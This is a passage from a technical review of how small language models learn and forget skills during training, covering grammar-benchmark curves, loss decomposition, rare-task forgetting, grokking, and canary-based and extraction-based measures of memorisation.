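Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 of the model's 144 attention heads that appeared to be hurting its performance, and replaced each head's output with its average output on prompts without a repeated name. The model's preference shifted towards the correct name. When they changed what those heads read at the first mention of John to another name, the heads promoted that name instead, which showed that they were copying names from the prompt. Copying favours John, the wrong answer, because his name appears twice. In the finished model, a different head in the ninth layer attends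 to the second mention of John and lowers John's score. This head gave that mention under 1% of its attention at the low point and 85% a thousand steps later. When Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the model at step 2,000 and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%.

So the dip occurred because the model learned one useful ability before another that corrects it. Someone who ran the naming probe only at step 2,000 would have concluded that the model was broken, and someone who ran it only at the end would have missed the dip. This gives a third possible explanation for a falling score, besides forgetting and better prediction, though Li and Sreedhar's scores had not recovered by the end of training.

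The timing was similar in the 410-million and one-billion-parameter Pythia models. Two GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B, an open model from another family, showed related reversals, in which disrupting some internal information helped early in training and did severe harm later. Dahiya and Blondin do not say that these models share a mechanism, and they do not explain why copying comes first.

### Grammar scores that average out

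In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) plotted scores on each of the 67 tests in the BLiMP grammar benchmark at 19 points in training. Each test consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. They used four small models of their own, with 3 or 11 million parameters, and six Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion.

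Bunzeck and Zarrieß sorted the curves by shape. The textbook shape, fast early gains followed by a plateau, described 33% of the curves from their own models and 46% of those from Pythia. S-shaped curves, which start slowly and then rise suddenly, made up 12% and 13% respectively, and U-shaped curves, which dip and recover, made up 12% and 4%. Another 27% and 22% were what they call ill-behaved, meaning that the score fell after a good start or never settled. The rest were flat throughout. The percentages are rough because the sorting was partly by eye, but the share of ill-behaved curves is large in both families. Larger models had fewer of them.

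Average scores hide many of these changes. Within one area of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, the curves for some pairs of tests were near mirror images, with one test improving as the other got worse. A growing bias towards plural verbs would produce this pattern, because the model would improve on sentences with plural subjects and get worse on the others, leaving the average unchanged. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suggest, in line with earlier work, that models learn features that help on one test and hurt on another.

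Test scores can reflect word frequency rather than grammar. In one pronoun test, the grammatical sentence always has a word like "her" where the ungrammatical one has "herself". "Her" is about 27 times as frequent in a large corpus of British web text, so a model could pass by preferring the more common word. Scores on this test were nearly perfect and almost flat from the start. The test would not detect a model that had never learned the rule, but the same model would score very poorly on a test where the rarer word was correct.

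### Splitting the loss

To find changes in skills that the average loss may hide, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that splits the loss both by example and by direction of change in the weights.

One way to separate skills is to record the loss on each token and group the tokens whose losses fall at the same time. But predicting one token may require several skills. The correct digit in a sum, for example, depends on both adding a column and carrying from the previous one, and the token's loss combines errors from both.

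The second division tries to separate them. Training moves the weights through a space with one dimension per weight. At regular intervals Kangaslahti and colleagues find the direction in which the loss surface curves most sharply, and add it to a list, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. Between two checkpoints, the change in a token's loss is then approximately a sum over the directions b on the list:

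change in loss ≈ Σ [ (g·b)(d·b) + ½ c (d·b)² ]

In this formula, g is the slope of that token's loss, d is the change in the weights between the checkpoints, and c is the curvature of the loss along b. Each term is the change in loss due to movement in one direction. If movement in one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.3 nats and movement in another raises it by 0.3, the token's ordinary loss doesn't change, but POLCA records both effects. Adding up a token's terms for one direction over time gives a learning curve for that direction, and the researchers group tokens with similar curves.

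The researchers tested POLCA on a model of 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss separated the digits by position, but did not separate tokens that involved a carry from those that did not. In the group with the highest share of carries, 51% of the tokens involved one, about the same as in a random group. In the corresponding POLCA group, 97% did. More than a third of the POLCA groups also improved suddenly after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

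The results are less clean for a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, because nobody knows in advance which skills to expect. The researchers kept 26 directions, and 22 of them had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. They chose the final descriptions partly by hand. Along one direction, the loss rose on one of two groups of similar noun phrases as it fell on the other, much like the mirrored BLiMP curves.

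POLCA is much better at finding skills that a model gains than skills it loses, because for each direction Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded the tokens whose loss rose overall. This removed nearly half the tokens in the arithmetic test and just over half in the English one. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of computing, and the team has tried it only on small models.

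### Why training would discard a skill

By 2023, researchers had seen a skill vanish under more controlled conditions, in transformers trained on artificial data. The models could answer a question either by using examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or by recalling answers stored in their weights. In-context learning appeared first, then gave way to recall while the training loss kept falling.

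The end of that story is unsurprising if recall gives the lower loss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) raises the harder question of why the less accurate solution should appear at all, only to fade. The theory behind the local learning coefficient offers a possible answer. It compares solutions by a quantity that, apart from smaller terms, is

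n × loss + coefficient × ln n

and the solution with the lower total wins. Say a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a more intricate one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. With few examples the second term dominates and the simple solution wins. At about 43,000 examples the difference in loss catches up, and the intricate one takes over from then on. If the simple solution happened to be the one that a probe was testing, the score would rise and later collapse, and the loss would improve at the moment of collapse. Strictly, the formula describes Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible settings of the weights against the evidence. Hoogland and colleagues treat its application to ordinary training as an analogy.

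On such an account, the loss can still help predict skills. *Emergence, pretraining loss and associative recall* explores, in a toy model, the idea that the arrival of an ability depends largely on the training loss. The collapses Li and Sreedhar observed are compatible with this idea, since they happened in every seed. But skill would have to rise and then fall as the loss decreased, and nobody could judge a model's skill from its loss without first running the probe throughout training.

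## Rare tasks that small models fail to retain

A model can also forget what it has learned of a skill before it sees the next example of it, so that no probe ever detects the skill. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer this as one reason small models fail at tasks that are rare in their training text. To control exactly how rare each task was, they invented two tasks and mixed them into ordinary text, a method borrowed from researchers who plant strings in training data to measure memorisation.

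### Two artificial tasks in ordinary text

Both tasks use 100 tokens that Huang and colleagues drew at random from the vocabulary and numbered from 0 to 99. The numbers never appear in the text. In the comparison task, the model reads two of these tokens and must predict a third, which shows whether the first has the lower number. For example, "pony" in "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a lower number than "analyze". In the modular addition task, the third token's number is the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Half of each task's 10,000 possible pairs went into the training text and the other half served as a test, so a model that had only memorised the training pairs would fail the test.

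Huang and colleagues trained five models on 210 billion tokens of ordinary text from Dolma, an open training corpus. The models had 7 million, 29 million, 371 million, 1.3 billion and 4.7 billion parameters, so the largest is outside the range of small models. They differ mainly in width, the number of values the network uses to represent each token. For the comparison task, each training step covered 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 4.2 million tokens, so one instance of the task per step is a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or one instance every ten steps. At one instance per step, each of the 5,000 training pairs appeared about ten times over the whole run.

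At 10 to 100 instances per step, models of all five sizes learned the comparison task in roughly the same way. At one instance per step, the smaller models' loss on the task levelled off one after another, while the larger models reached lower loss. Modular addition was harder, and only the larger models showed grokking on it, and only at the higher frequencies. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to get unseen ones right.

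The models that solved the comparison task had learned the hidden order of the tokens. In one of them, Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the first layer's activations that encodes a token's rank. When they overwrote a token's value along that direction with another token's, the model's answer changed as predicted in 96% of cases. The ordering was easier to find in larger models and in models that had seen more examples.

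### How common tasks crowd out rare ones

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had already proposed that networks learn skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the training data. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that single tokens follow the same order, with rare ones learned much later than common ones even though the loss curve is smooth. Huang and colleagues try to explain why a small model never learns the rarest skills.

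They start with a toy network that compresses 1,024 inputs into N numbers and must solve 32 tasks from those numbers alone. Each task depends on its own set of directions in the input. The most common task makes up about 62% of the examples and the rarest 0.06%. The loss is lowest when the network keeps the N directions with the highest utility:

utility of a direction = frequency of its task × its contribution to that task's answer

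A direction that contributes fully to the answer of the rarest task has a utility of 0.0006. A direction that contributes only 0.002 to the most common task has a utility of 0.0012, twice as much, so a network with room for one more direction will slightly refine its answer to the common task instead of learning the rare one. When each task needed just one direction, a network of width N learned almost exactly the N most common tasks. Ten times more training did not help with the tasks left out.

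This describes where training ends up. The second part of the explanation concerns how it gets there. All tasks share the same weights, and as long as the network still makes errors on the common tasks, every step adjusts the weights to reduce them. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on that adjustment:

pull of the common tasks ≤ 2 × √(λ × δ)

Here δ is the error remaining on the common tasks and λ is the strength of their strongest direction. A wide network can bring δ close to zero, which makes the pull fade, but a narrow network runs out of capacity before δ gets that small, so the pull continues.

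In the simplest case, one neuron serves two tasks, and θ measures how far it has turned towards the rare one. If an update for the rare task turns it by θ₀ and G updates for the common task follow, then

θ ≈ θ₀ × e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, half of what the neuron learned is gone after 35 updates and 86% after 100. If the next rare example arrives 500 updates later, the neuron has to start again. With two neurons, one specialised in each task and the rare task survived.

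If small models forget a task between appearances, longer gaps should hurt even when the total number of examples stays the same. Huang and colleagues tested this on language models by adding N comparison instances every N steps, with N between 1 and 100. Larger gaps led to a higher loss on the task, although small gaps made almost no difference. This fits the theory, but forgetting may not be the only cause. Putting a hundred instances in one step also replaces a hundred weight updates on the task with a single update, which is unlikely to be a hundred times as large.

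Huang and colleagues also measured the updates to the neurons most involved in the comparison task. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, updates from ordinary text were almost exactly at right angles to the direction that improves the task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.00008 (1 would mean the same direction). In the 29-million-parameter model, the average was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09. They interpret this as random interference. The positive average alone would mean that ordinary text was pushing the weights slightly towards the task, so the evidence for interference is how much the similarity varies from step to step.

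### Making the task more frequent

Varying the frequency of the rare tasks directly tested whether showing them more often helps small models learn them. Going from one comparison instance per step to ten made the smaller models follow the same course as the largest. Each instance takes up four tokens, including its end marker, so this meant replacing about 40 tokens in every 4.2 million, which takes far less compute than training a larger model. For modular addition, however, the smaller models did not grok even at the higher frequencies. Huang and colleagues say only that raising a task's frequency "might" be more efficient than raising the model's size. Their theory also implies that a network with no free capacity can learn a new direction only by dropping another.

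*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) also supports the idea of a threshold. It found that small models never learned the correct way to compare two entities if the density of examples in their training data was below a critical level. Natural text contains few such examples. Among the OLMo-2 open models, which were trained on natural text, those with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned the correct method, while those with 13 and 32 billion did.

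Models do not always retain facts they see repeatedly, though. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained existing models further on documents with updated facts. How often an entity had appeared in the original training data was the best predictor of whether a model learned the new facts about it. But even for frequent entities, the models improved briefly and then got worse. When a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the documents 100 times, its perplexity fell and then levelled off, while its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

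Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested a related remedy for forgetting during fine-tuning. They had a model generate text resembling its original training data, then penalised changes in its predictions on that text as it learned something new. This nearly eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity, but not in a 6-million-parameter model that had already trained on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish. That model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

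### How little the rare task moves the loss

A model that has learned the format of the comparison task but not the order of the tokens can at best give each of the two labels a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Learning the order can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.69 nats on one token per instance. Multiplying this by the task's frequency gives the largest possible effect on the average loss.

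| Instances per step | Frequency | Largest fall in average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.000017 |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000017 |
| 1 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00000017 |
| 1 every ten steps | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.000000017 |

At one instance per step, the fall in average loss is about 30,000 times smaller than in the earlier example of sums, and far smaller than the usual variation between seeds. The average loss therefore can't show whether a model has learned to compare the tokens. At the top of the range, where modular addition makes up 7.8 × 10⁻³ of the tokens, a model that stops guessing among 100 answers lowers its loss by up to 4.6 nats on each of those tokens. This lowers the average loss by up to 0.036 nats, which is easily visible.

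Most of the paper's comparisons are between models of different sizes trained on the same data, and the larger ones also predict ordinary text better. In an appendix, however, Huang and colleagues plot loss on the comparison task against held-out loss on C4, a collection of web text. At one instance per step, larger models had a lower task loss than smaller ones at the same C4 loss. They did so despite probably having seen fewer instances of the task, since a larger model usually reaches a given loss in fewer steps. At 10 to 100 instances per step, this advantage disappeared, and C4 loss predicted task loss well regardless of model size.

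Marek and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to the same loss on English web text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish to a fixed target. The larger models forgot less English. Among models with 6 million parameters, those originally trained for longer forgot more. Models with the same loss before fine-tuning therefore differed in how much they could still learn without losing something else.

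### When the smallest network does best

Greater size helped or did no harm in all these experiments, but Barron and White (2025) found a case in which it hurt in *Too Big to Think*. They trained four very small transformers, which read text one character at a time, on sums and differences of the digits 0 to 9. They left out the four expressions that combine 5 and 7 (5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5) and later tested each network on each one ten times. They also trained the same designs to recite 50 capital cities, first as a separate task and then together with the arithmetic.

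| Parameters | Withheld sums, trained on arithmetic only | Capitals, trained on capitals only | Withheld sums, trained on both | Capitals, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The parameter counts are for the arithmetic networks; the others are slightly larger because their text uses more characters. Barron and White conclude that a network too small to store its examples has to find the rule behind them, while a larger one stores them instead. On the full set of sums, the smallest network scored 100% and the others 98%, so the difference was barely visible in the average over all sums. Validation loss could not have shown it, because the validation data were the same as the training data.

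The evidence for a general rule is thin. The 40 trials are four questions asked ten times each. Barron and White set the smallest network's size by enlarging it until it learned the arithmetic. They checked each network every 250 steps and report its best result, including on the withheld sums. The largest network also had a learning rate a thousand times lower than the others. When they tested the smallest network on numbers up to 19, leaving out sums it could have seen, it got 0% of additions and 4.75% of subtractions right. It had filled gaps in a small table without learning to add, which Barron and White call narrow extrapolation.

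Their explanation is also doubtful. Storing the 196 training answers takes at most about 830 bits, since each answer is one of 19 possible numbers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so the smallest network could store about 5,300 bits. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in networks closer to this size, but even that is enough. They trained such networks on division modulo a prime number, with ten seeds for each size. Some networks that could easily have memorised the examples still learned the rule at once, because that took less time than memorising. Larger networks memorised faster, so they memorised first and learned the rule later. Size delayed learning the rule in those experiments but did not prevent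 it, though Barron and White's largest network still failed after 1.5 million steps.

The setting is also far from that of a real language model. Barron and White report that each step covered half the dataset, so each network saw every sum about 15,000 times, and the largest had over 50,000 parameters for each sum. Huang and colleagues' models had to learn a rare task from among billions of tokens of other text, and the larger ones did better on the unseen pairs. One of Barron and White's results does agree with Huang and colleagues' study. When they added the capitals to the smallest network's training, its accuracy on addition fell from 100% to 31%, as we would expect if the two tasks were competing for the same few weights.

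Larger models can still do worse on unseen cases in a setting closer to real knowledge. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained models of many sizes on 310,116 facts from a database and tested them on facts they could only infer, such as who someone's grandfather is, given two facts about fathers. Training loss fell steadily with model size, but after long training, loss on the inferred facts fell only up to a certain size and then rose. Larger models could match the best result if training stopped early enough, so the increase came from training too long on a fixed set of facts, and it did not show up in the training loss.

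## Planted strings and tests of verbatim memorisation

Unlike Huang and colleagues' artificial tasks, the strings that researchers plant to measure memorisation follow no rule, so a model can predict them only if it has stored them. Storing a random string does not help the model predict any other text, so it does not lower held-out loss, and it barely changes training loss. Suppose a developer plants one random nine-digit number in a corpus of five million characters. A model that treats all ten possible digits as equally likely has a loss of 2.3 nats on each digit of the number, or 20.7 nats in total. Memorising the number removes that loss but lowers the average training loss by only about 0.000004 nats per character, so the developer needs a separate test to tell whether the model has stored it.

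### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, call such a string a canary. They first trained a tiny LSTM, an older design than the transformer, to predict text one character at a time. It had about 600,000 parameters. The training data was five megabytes of financial news plus one sentence giving a social security number, and they stopped training when validation loss was lowest. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the network completed the number.

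The loss on a canary is hard to interpret by itself. A decent model of English gives a nursery rhyme a higher probability than a string of unrelated words, even if it trained on the unrelated words and never saw the rhyme. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the canary with other strings of the same form that they did not plant. If the form is "The random number is" followed by nine digits, there are a billion candidates. The model scores each one, and the rank of the canary is its place in the list when the most probable candidate comes first. Then

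exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

With a billion candidates, the first term is 29.9. A canary of rank 1 therefore has an exposure of 29.9 bits, and one of rank 1,000 has 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. A string that the model never saw would typically rank in the middle of the list, which gives an exposure of 1 bit. Each further bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the candidates in rank order. An attacker finds a canary of rank 1,000 on guess 1,000, but would need about 500 million guesses on average without the model.

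In one run, the planted number, 281265017, ranked first in probability. The second-ranked number differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less probable. A user who typed "The random number is" and let the model continue would still not have seen the canary, because the most probable first digit was 0. High exposure means that someone can recover the string by searching, but the model may not produce it on its own.

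To test whether exposure predicts recovery, Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program that extends the most probable partial strings first. They trained many models to the same test accuracy but with different exposures. With about a billion candidates, the search always succeeded when exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. Ranking a billion candidates exactly would give an exposure of at most 29.9 bits. Scoring every candidate is slow, however, so they usually scored a sample, fitted a smooth curve to the results and extrapolated, which can give higher values.

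### Exposure and held-out loss

Exposure rises early in training. In a run on a tenth of the financial news, where the canary appeared once in each pass through the data, exposure was 3 bits after one pass and 8 bits after three. It jumped each time the network trained on the batch containing the canary, then drifted, mostly downward, until the next pass. Huang and colleagues described the same cycle of learning and partial forgetting for rare tasks.

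Another run used only a twentieth of the text, so the network soon began to overfit. Test loss fell until the tenth pass and then rose. Exposure rose until the tenth pass and then went no higher, although training loss kept falling. The network therefore memorised the canary while its predictions on new text were still improving. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss, a standard precaution against overfitting, would have produced the model with the highest exposure.

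Held-out loss is also a poor way to choose between finished models. Carlini and colleagues planted a string of eight random words five times in 500 megabytes of Wikipedia text and trained word-level models on it with many settings. Test perplexity and exposure were only weakly correlated (−0.32). The model with the best perplexity had memorised the string well enough for it to be extracted, while others with similar perplexity had much lower exposure.

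The four networks in the next table trained on the financial news with one canary. Two of them used differential privacy, which limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise to each update. RMSProp is a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight.

| Training method | Test loss | Estimated exposure (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| RMSProp | 1.17 | 31.0 |
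| RMSProp, tiny amount of noise | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| RMSProp, much more noise | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| Plain gradient descent, no noise | 1.86 | 9.5 |

The network with the worst test loss had memorised more than either of the noisy ones. The best two differed by 0.09 in loss and by 28 bits in exposure. In this table, lower test loss did not consistently go with either more or less memorisation of the training text.

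### Reciting a passage word for word

Computing exposure requires a list of candidates, which exists for a nine-digit number but not for a paragraph from a novel. For ordinary text, researchers usually test extraction instead. A passage is k-extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the k preceding tokens from the training data and picking the most probable token at every step. Studies of Pythia commonly give the model 32 tokens and require it to reproduce the next 32.

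The test is strict because one wrong token counts as failure. A model with a 90% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, would get 32 in a row right about 3% of the time. At 98% per token, it would succeed about half the time. As with other pass/fail tests, steady improvement in per-token accuracy can therefore look like a sudden gain.

The loss on a passage can reveal memorisation at fewer copies than exact recitation does. For *Hubble* (2025), a set of open models with about 1 or 8 billion parameters, Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted book passages, Wikipedia passages, biographies and test questions in a web corpus. They randomly assigned each passage between 0 and 256 copies, so the passages with no copies are a fair comparison group. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models, which is larger than the small models this report covers, four copies of a Wikipedia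 passage were enough to lower its loss by a statistically significant amount. Exact recitation of 100 tokens from a 50-token prompt began to show a difference only at 16 copies. Wei and colleagues point out that the choice of measure can therefore shape the conclusion in copyright disputes.

Even the loss on single passages detects little memorisation in the smaller models. The table shows results for the model with about 1 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen planted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text of the same kind that was left out of the training data, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

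| Copies planted | Book passages | Biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Memorisation depends on the size of the corpus as well as the number of copies. Wei and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on the same planted text within either 100 or 500 billion tokens. At the same number of copies, the models trained on the larger corpus showed weaker memorisation on nearly every test. A result such as "memorised after 16 copies" therefore applies only to a particular corpus size.

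### Equal held-out loss, different memories

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, give the most direct comparison of models that predict new text equally well but differ in what they have memorised. They trained a transformer with 344 million parameters on 20,000 stories from TinyStories that appeared once each and 100 that appeared 128 times each. Copies of the repeated stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 training examples, or 39%, far more repetition than in an ordinary corpus.

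Under standard training, the loss on the repeated stories fell close to zero. Validation loss fell at the same time, so it did not reveal that the network was memorising. The repetition was also useful, since a network trained without the repeated stories had a higher validation loss.

Ghosal and colleagues propose changing the blocks of neurons that follow attention in each transformer layer. They keep 70% of these neurons active for every story and reserve the other 30% as "memorisation sinks". Each story's identification number selects a fixed 30% of the sinks, about 9% of the neurons in the block, and these switch on whenever that story appears. After training, the researchers remove all the sinks.

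The design relies on the forgetting that Huang and colleagues described. Neurons active for every story partly lose the details of one story before it returns, but that story's sinks are idle during most other stories and retain more. Once the sinks have stored the details, the story's training loss is low when it next appears, so it causes only small updates to the shared neurons. The shared neurons still learn what the stories have in common, because every story reinforces it. An earlier attempt to separate these common features from the details let repeated stories update only a reserved set of neurons, and it gave a worse validation loss even before the researchers removed anything.

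With the sinks removed, the network's validation loss was comparable to that of the standard network. Its loss on the repeated stories was about 66% of the loss of a network that had not memorised them, while the standard network's loss on those stories was almost zero. The researchers repeated the comparison with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on one and two billion tokens of mostly general text with some repeated stories. Standard training gave a loss on the repeated stories about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Training with sinks closed at least half of that gap at a comparable validation loss.

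The comparison has three weaknesses. Ghosal and colleagues plot the validation losses and call them comparable without stating how far apart they are, and they chose the training settings that gave the lowest validation loss. The method also hurt performance more as the models got smaller, so the match in validation loss is least certain for the smallest models. Finally, they measured memorisation by the loss on the repeated stories, not by asking the models to recite them, so a model might still be able to recite part of a story that has two-thirds of its normal loss.

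Training loss would have been an even worse guide than validation loss. Ghosal and colleagues repeated one story every 40 steps and tracked the loss on it with its sinks switched on, as they are during training. Late in training, this loss was lower than under standard training. A developer who looked only at that curve would conclude that the network with sinks had memorised the story more thoroughly, which is true only while the sinks are in place.

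Hubble offers a weaker version of the same comparison. For each model trained with planted text, Wei and colleagues trained another without it. The two 1-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens had almost identical scores on three benchmarks. They scored 40% each on hard science questions, 76% each on questions about everyday physical tasks, and 95% and 94% on another science test. On a test of pronoun resolution, the model with planted text scored 45% and the other 41%, but in the pair trained on 100 billion tokens, the model with planted text scored 38% and the other 43%, so these differences look like noise. The planted text made up 0.016% of the larger corpus. If its loss would otherwise have been about 3 nats per token, memorising it perfectly would lower the average training loss by about 0.0005 nats, much less than the typical gap between two seeds in the earlier examples.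 Wei and colleagues did not report the two models' loss on ordinary text, so it is only presumably similar.

A third comparison edits a finished model. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, identified the weights in Pythia-1B that had contributed most to lowering the loss on 64 memorised passages. Setting a very small fraction of them to zero brought the number of 32-extractable passages close to zero. The loss on comparison passages rose by less than 0.1 nats, except when they zeroed the most weights. That is a small increase for an edit that removed nearly all recitation, but 0.1 nats is about ten times the typical difference between seeds, so the edited model did not have the same loss as the original. In Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to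 suppress recitation.

### Loss separates before recitation succeeds

Eichin and colleagues also studied how these memories formed. They sampled 128 passages from Pythia's training data in four groups of 32. The finished model had memorised two of these groups. The "recited" passages occurred more than five times in the data, and the "recollected" ones at most five times. Each was matched with a control group of passages that occurred about as often but that the model could not reproduce. The researchers left out code and passages that repeat themselves, since a model can continue those without having stored them.

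In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average loss on the recited passages dropped below that on the controls after 256 of the 143,000 training steps, and the loss on the recollected passages did so after about 1,000. By step 10,000 the model's most probable token was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, nearly twice the share in the controls. Strict extraction came much later, with almost half of the memorised passages 32-extractable around halfway through training, when the gap in loss was widest.

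This is good evidence that the loss on particular passages gives an earlier signal than recitation, but the early gap may not be memorisation. Eichin and colleagues chose the passages by the final outcome, and the control groups match them in number of copies but not in how predictable the text is. A passage made of stock phrases would have a low loss early in training and would also be easier to recite at the end. A random canary avoids this problem because the planted string is chosen at random from the candidates.

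The gap is also an average over groups, so it is less informative about any one passage. A simple classifier was 67 to 69% accurate at picking out the memorised passages up to step 256, against 50% for guessing. At step 10,000, it reached 84.4% using only the loss on the passage. Adding measurements of how training updates affect each passage raised this to 90.6%, a difference of about eight passages out of 128.

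Those measurements help explain why some passages need repetition. At each saved checkpoint, Eichin and colleagues simulated one training update on a batch that included the passage. They compared the direction in which each text in the batch pushed the weights with the direction that would lower the loss on the passage. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the passage's own contribution scored 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for controls. From about step 256, the rest of the batch pushed the weights towards higher loss on the recited passages, while its effect on the recollected ones was close to neutral. The model therefore needed many repeats of the recited passages to offset this, but could retain the recollected ones with few. The simulated updates leave out momentum, the part of each real update that carries over from earlier steps, because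 the Pythia release lacks the data needed to calculate it.

If training on other text makes a model forget a passage, it should matter when in training the passage appears. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and planted the same text during different stretches of training. A model that received the text only in the first quarter showed no memorisation at the end of training, while one that received it only in the last quarter memorised more than one that received it throughout. In checkpoints saved during training, measured memorisation rose while copies were being added, peaked after the last one, and then declined.

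A model that does worse on such a test may still store the text. In *Uncovering Latent Memories*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2024) found that a model could later recite some training sequences that it had earlier failed to recite, without seeing them again. Small random changes to the weights could also bring such sequences back. The paper calls these sequences latent memories and reports that the loss on a sequence can help identify them when recitation fails. A failed recitation at a single checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored the text, just as a wrong answer to a question does not show that it never stored the fact.

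### When the measures disagree

The choice of which tokens to score, among others, can change a memorisation probe's verdict. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) show this in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, using a 7-billion-parameter model, which is larger than the small models covered here. They fine-tuned the model until it reproduced all 20 planted canaries, each containing a random 16-character code. They then fine-tuned it further on material without the canaries and tested whether its memory of them had changed.

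Memorisation was measured in three ways: the average loss on the first 20 tokens of the answer containing the canary, the average loss on the 13 tokens that spell the secret code, and the share of canaries that the model recited exactly. The answer opens with ten tokens of introductory wording and a one-token label, so the secret runs from the 12th token to the 24th, and the 20-token window covers only its first nine.

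| Material used in further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, secret | Canaries recited, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items in screenshots | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 100%, 88% |
| Refusing harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100%, 100% |

After training on screenshots, the loss over the 20-token window did not change, yet the model failed to recite the canary in seven of 60 trials (12%). The damage was on the last token of the secret, four places beyond the end of the window, where the loss rose from about 0.0001 to about 0.12. The recitation test, however, exaggerated the damage. The failures involved only three of the 20 canaries, and when Fan and colleagues allowed 16 attempts at each canary, most with some randomness in the choice of tokens, the model produced the right code in 58 of the 60 trials.

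After training on refusals, the window's average loss was misleading in the opposite direction. It rose by 0.0150, more than a hundred times as much as in the screenshot case, but the model recited every canary. The ten introductory tokens make up half of the window, and their loss rose by 0.0297 on average, which accounts for 0.0149 of the increase. Someone relying on the window alone would have reported that the model was starting to forget its secrets, when it had only become less certain of the wording before them.

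Fan and colleagues picked these two cases from 34 combinations of settings after seeing the results, with three seeds each, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Neither case recurred in the same tests on smaller models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still reproduced every canary, with hardly any change in either loss. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model failed in a different way. Its loss on the secret rose by only 0.0006, but it reproduced 37% of the canaries after training on screenshots and none after training on refusals.

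This is probably because the loss on the secret is measured with the introductory wording already given, whereas in a recitation the model has to write that wording itself. The model's average loss over the first 20 tokens had risen by 0.56 to 0.81. If it begins the answer with other words, it never reaches the point where the secret would follow. The secret was apparently still in the weights, but the prompt no longer led the model to produce it.

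Tests of exact recitation can also fail for reasons unrelated to memory. Eichin and colleagues retested passages from a published list of sequences that Pythia models can recite, and 10 to 20% of them failed. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, which they attributed to tiny numerical differences between computers. When a test requires 32 correct tokens in a row, one changed token is enough for a memorised passage to be counted as not memorised.

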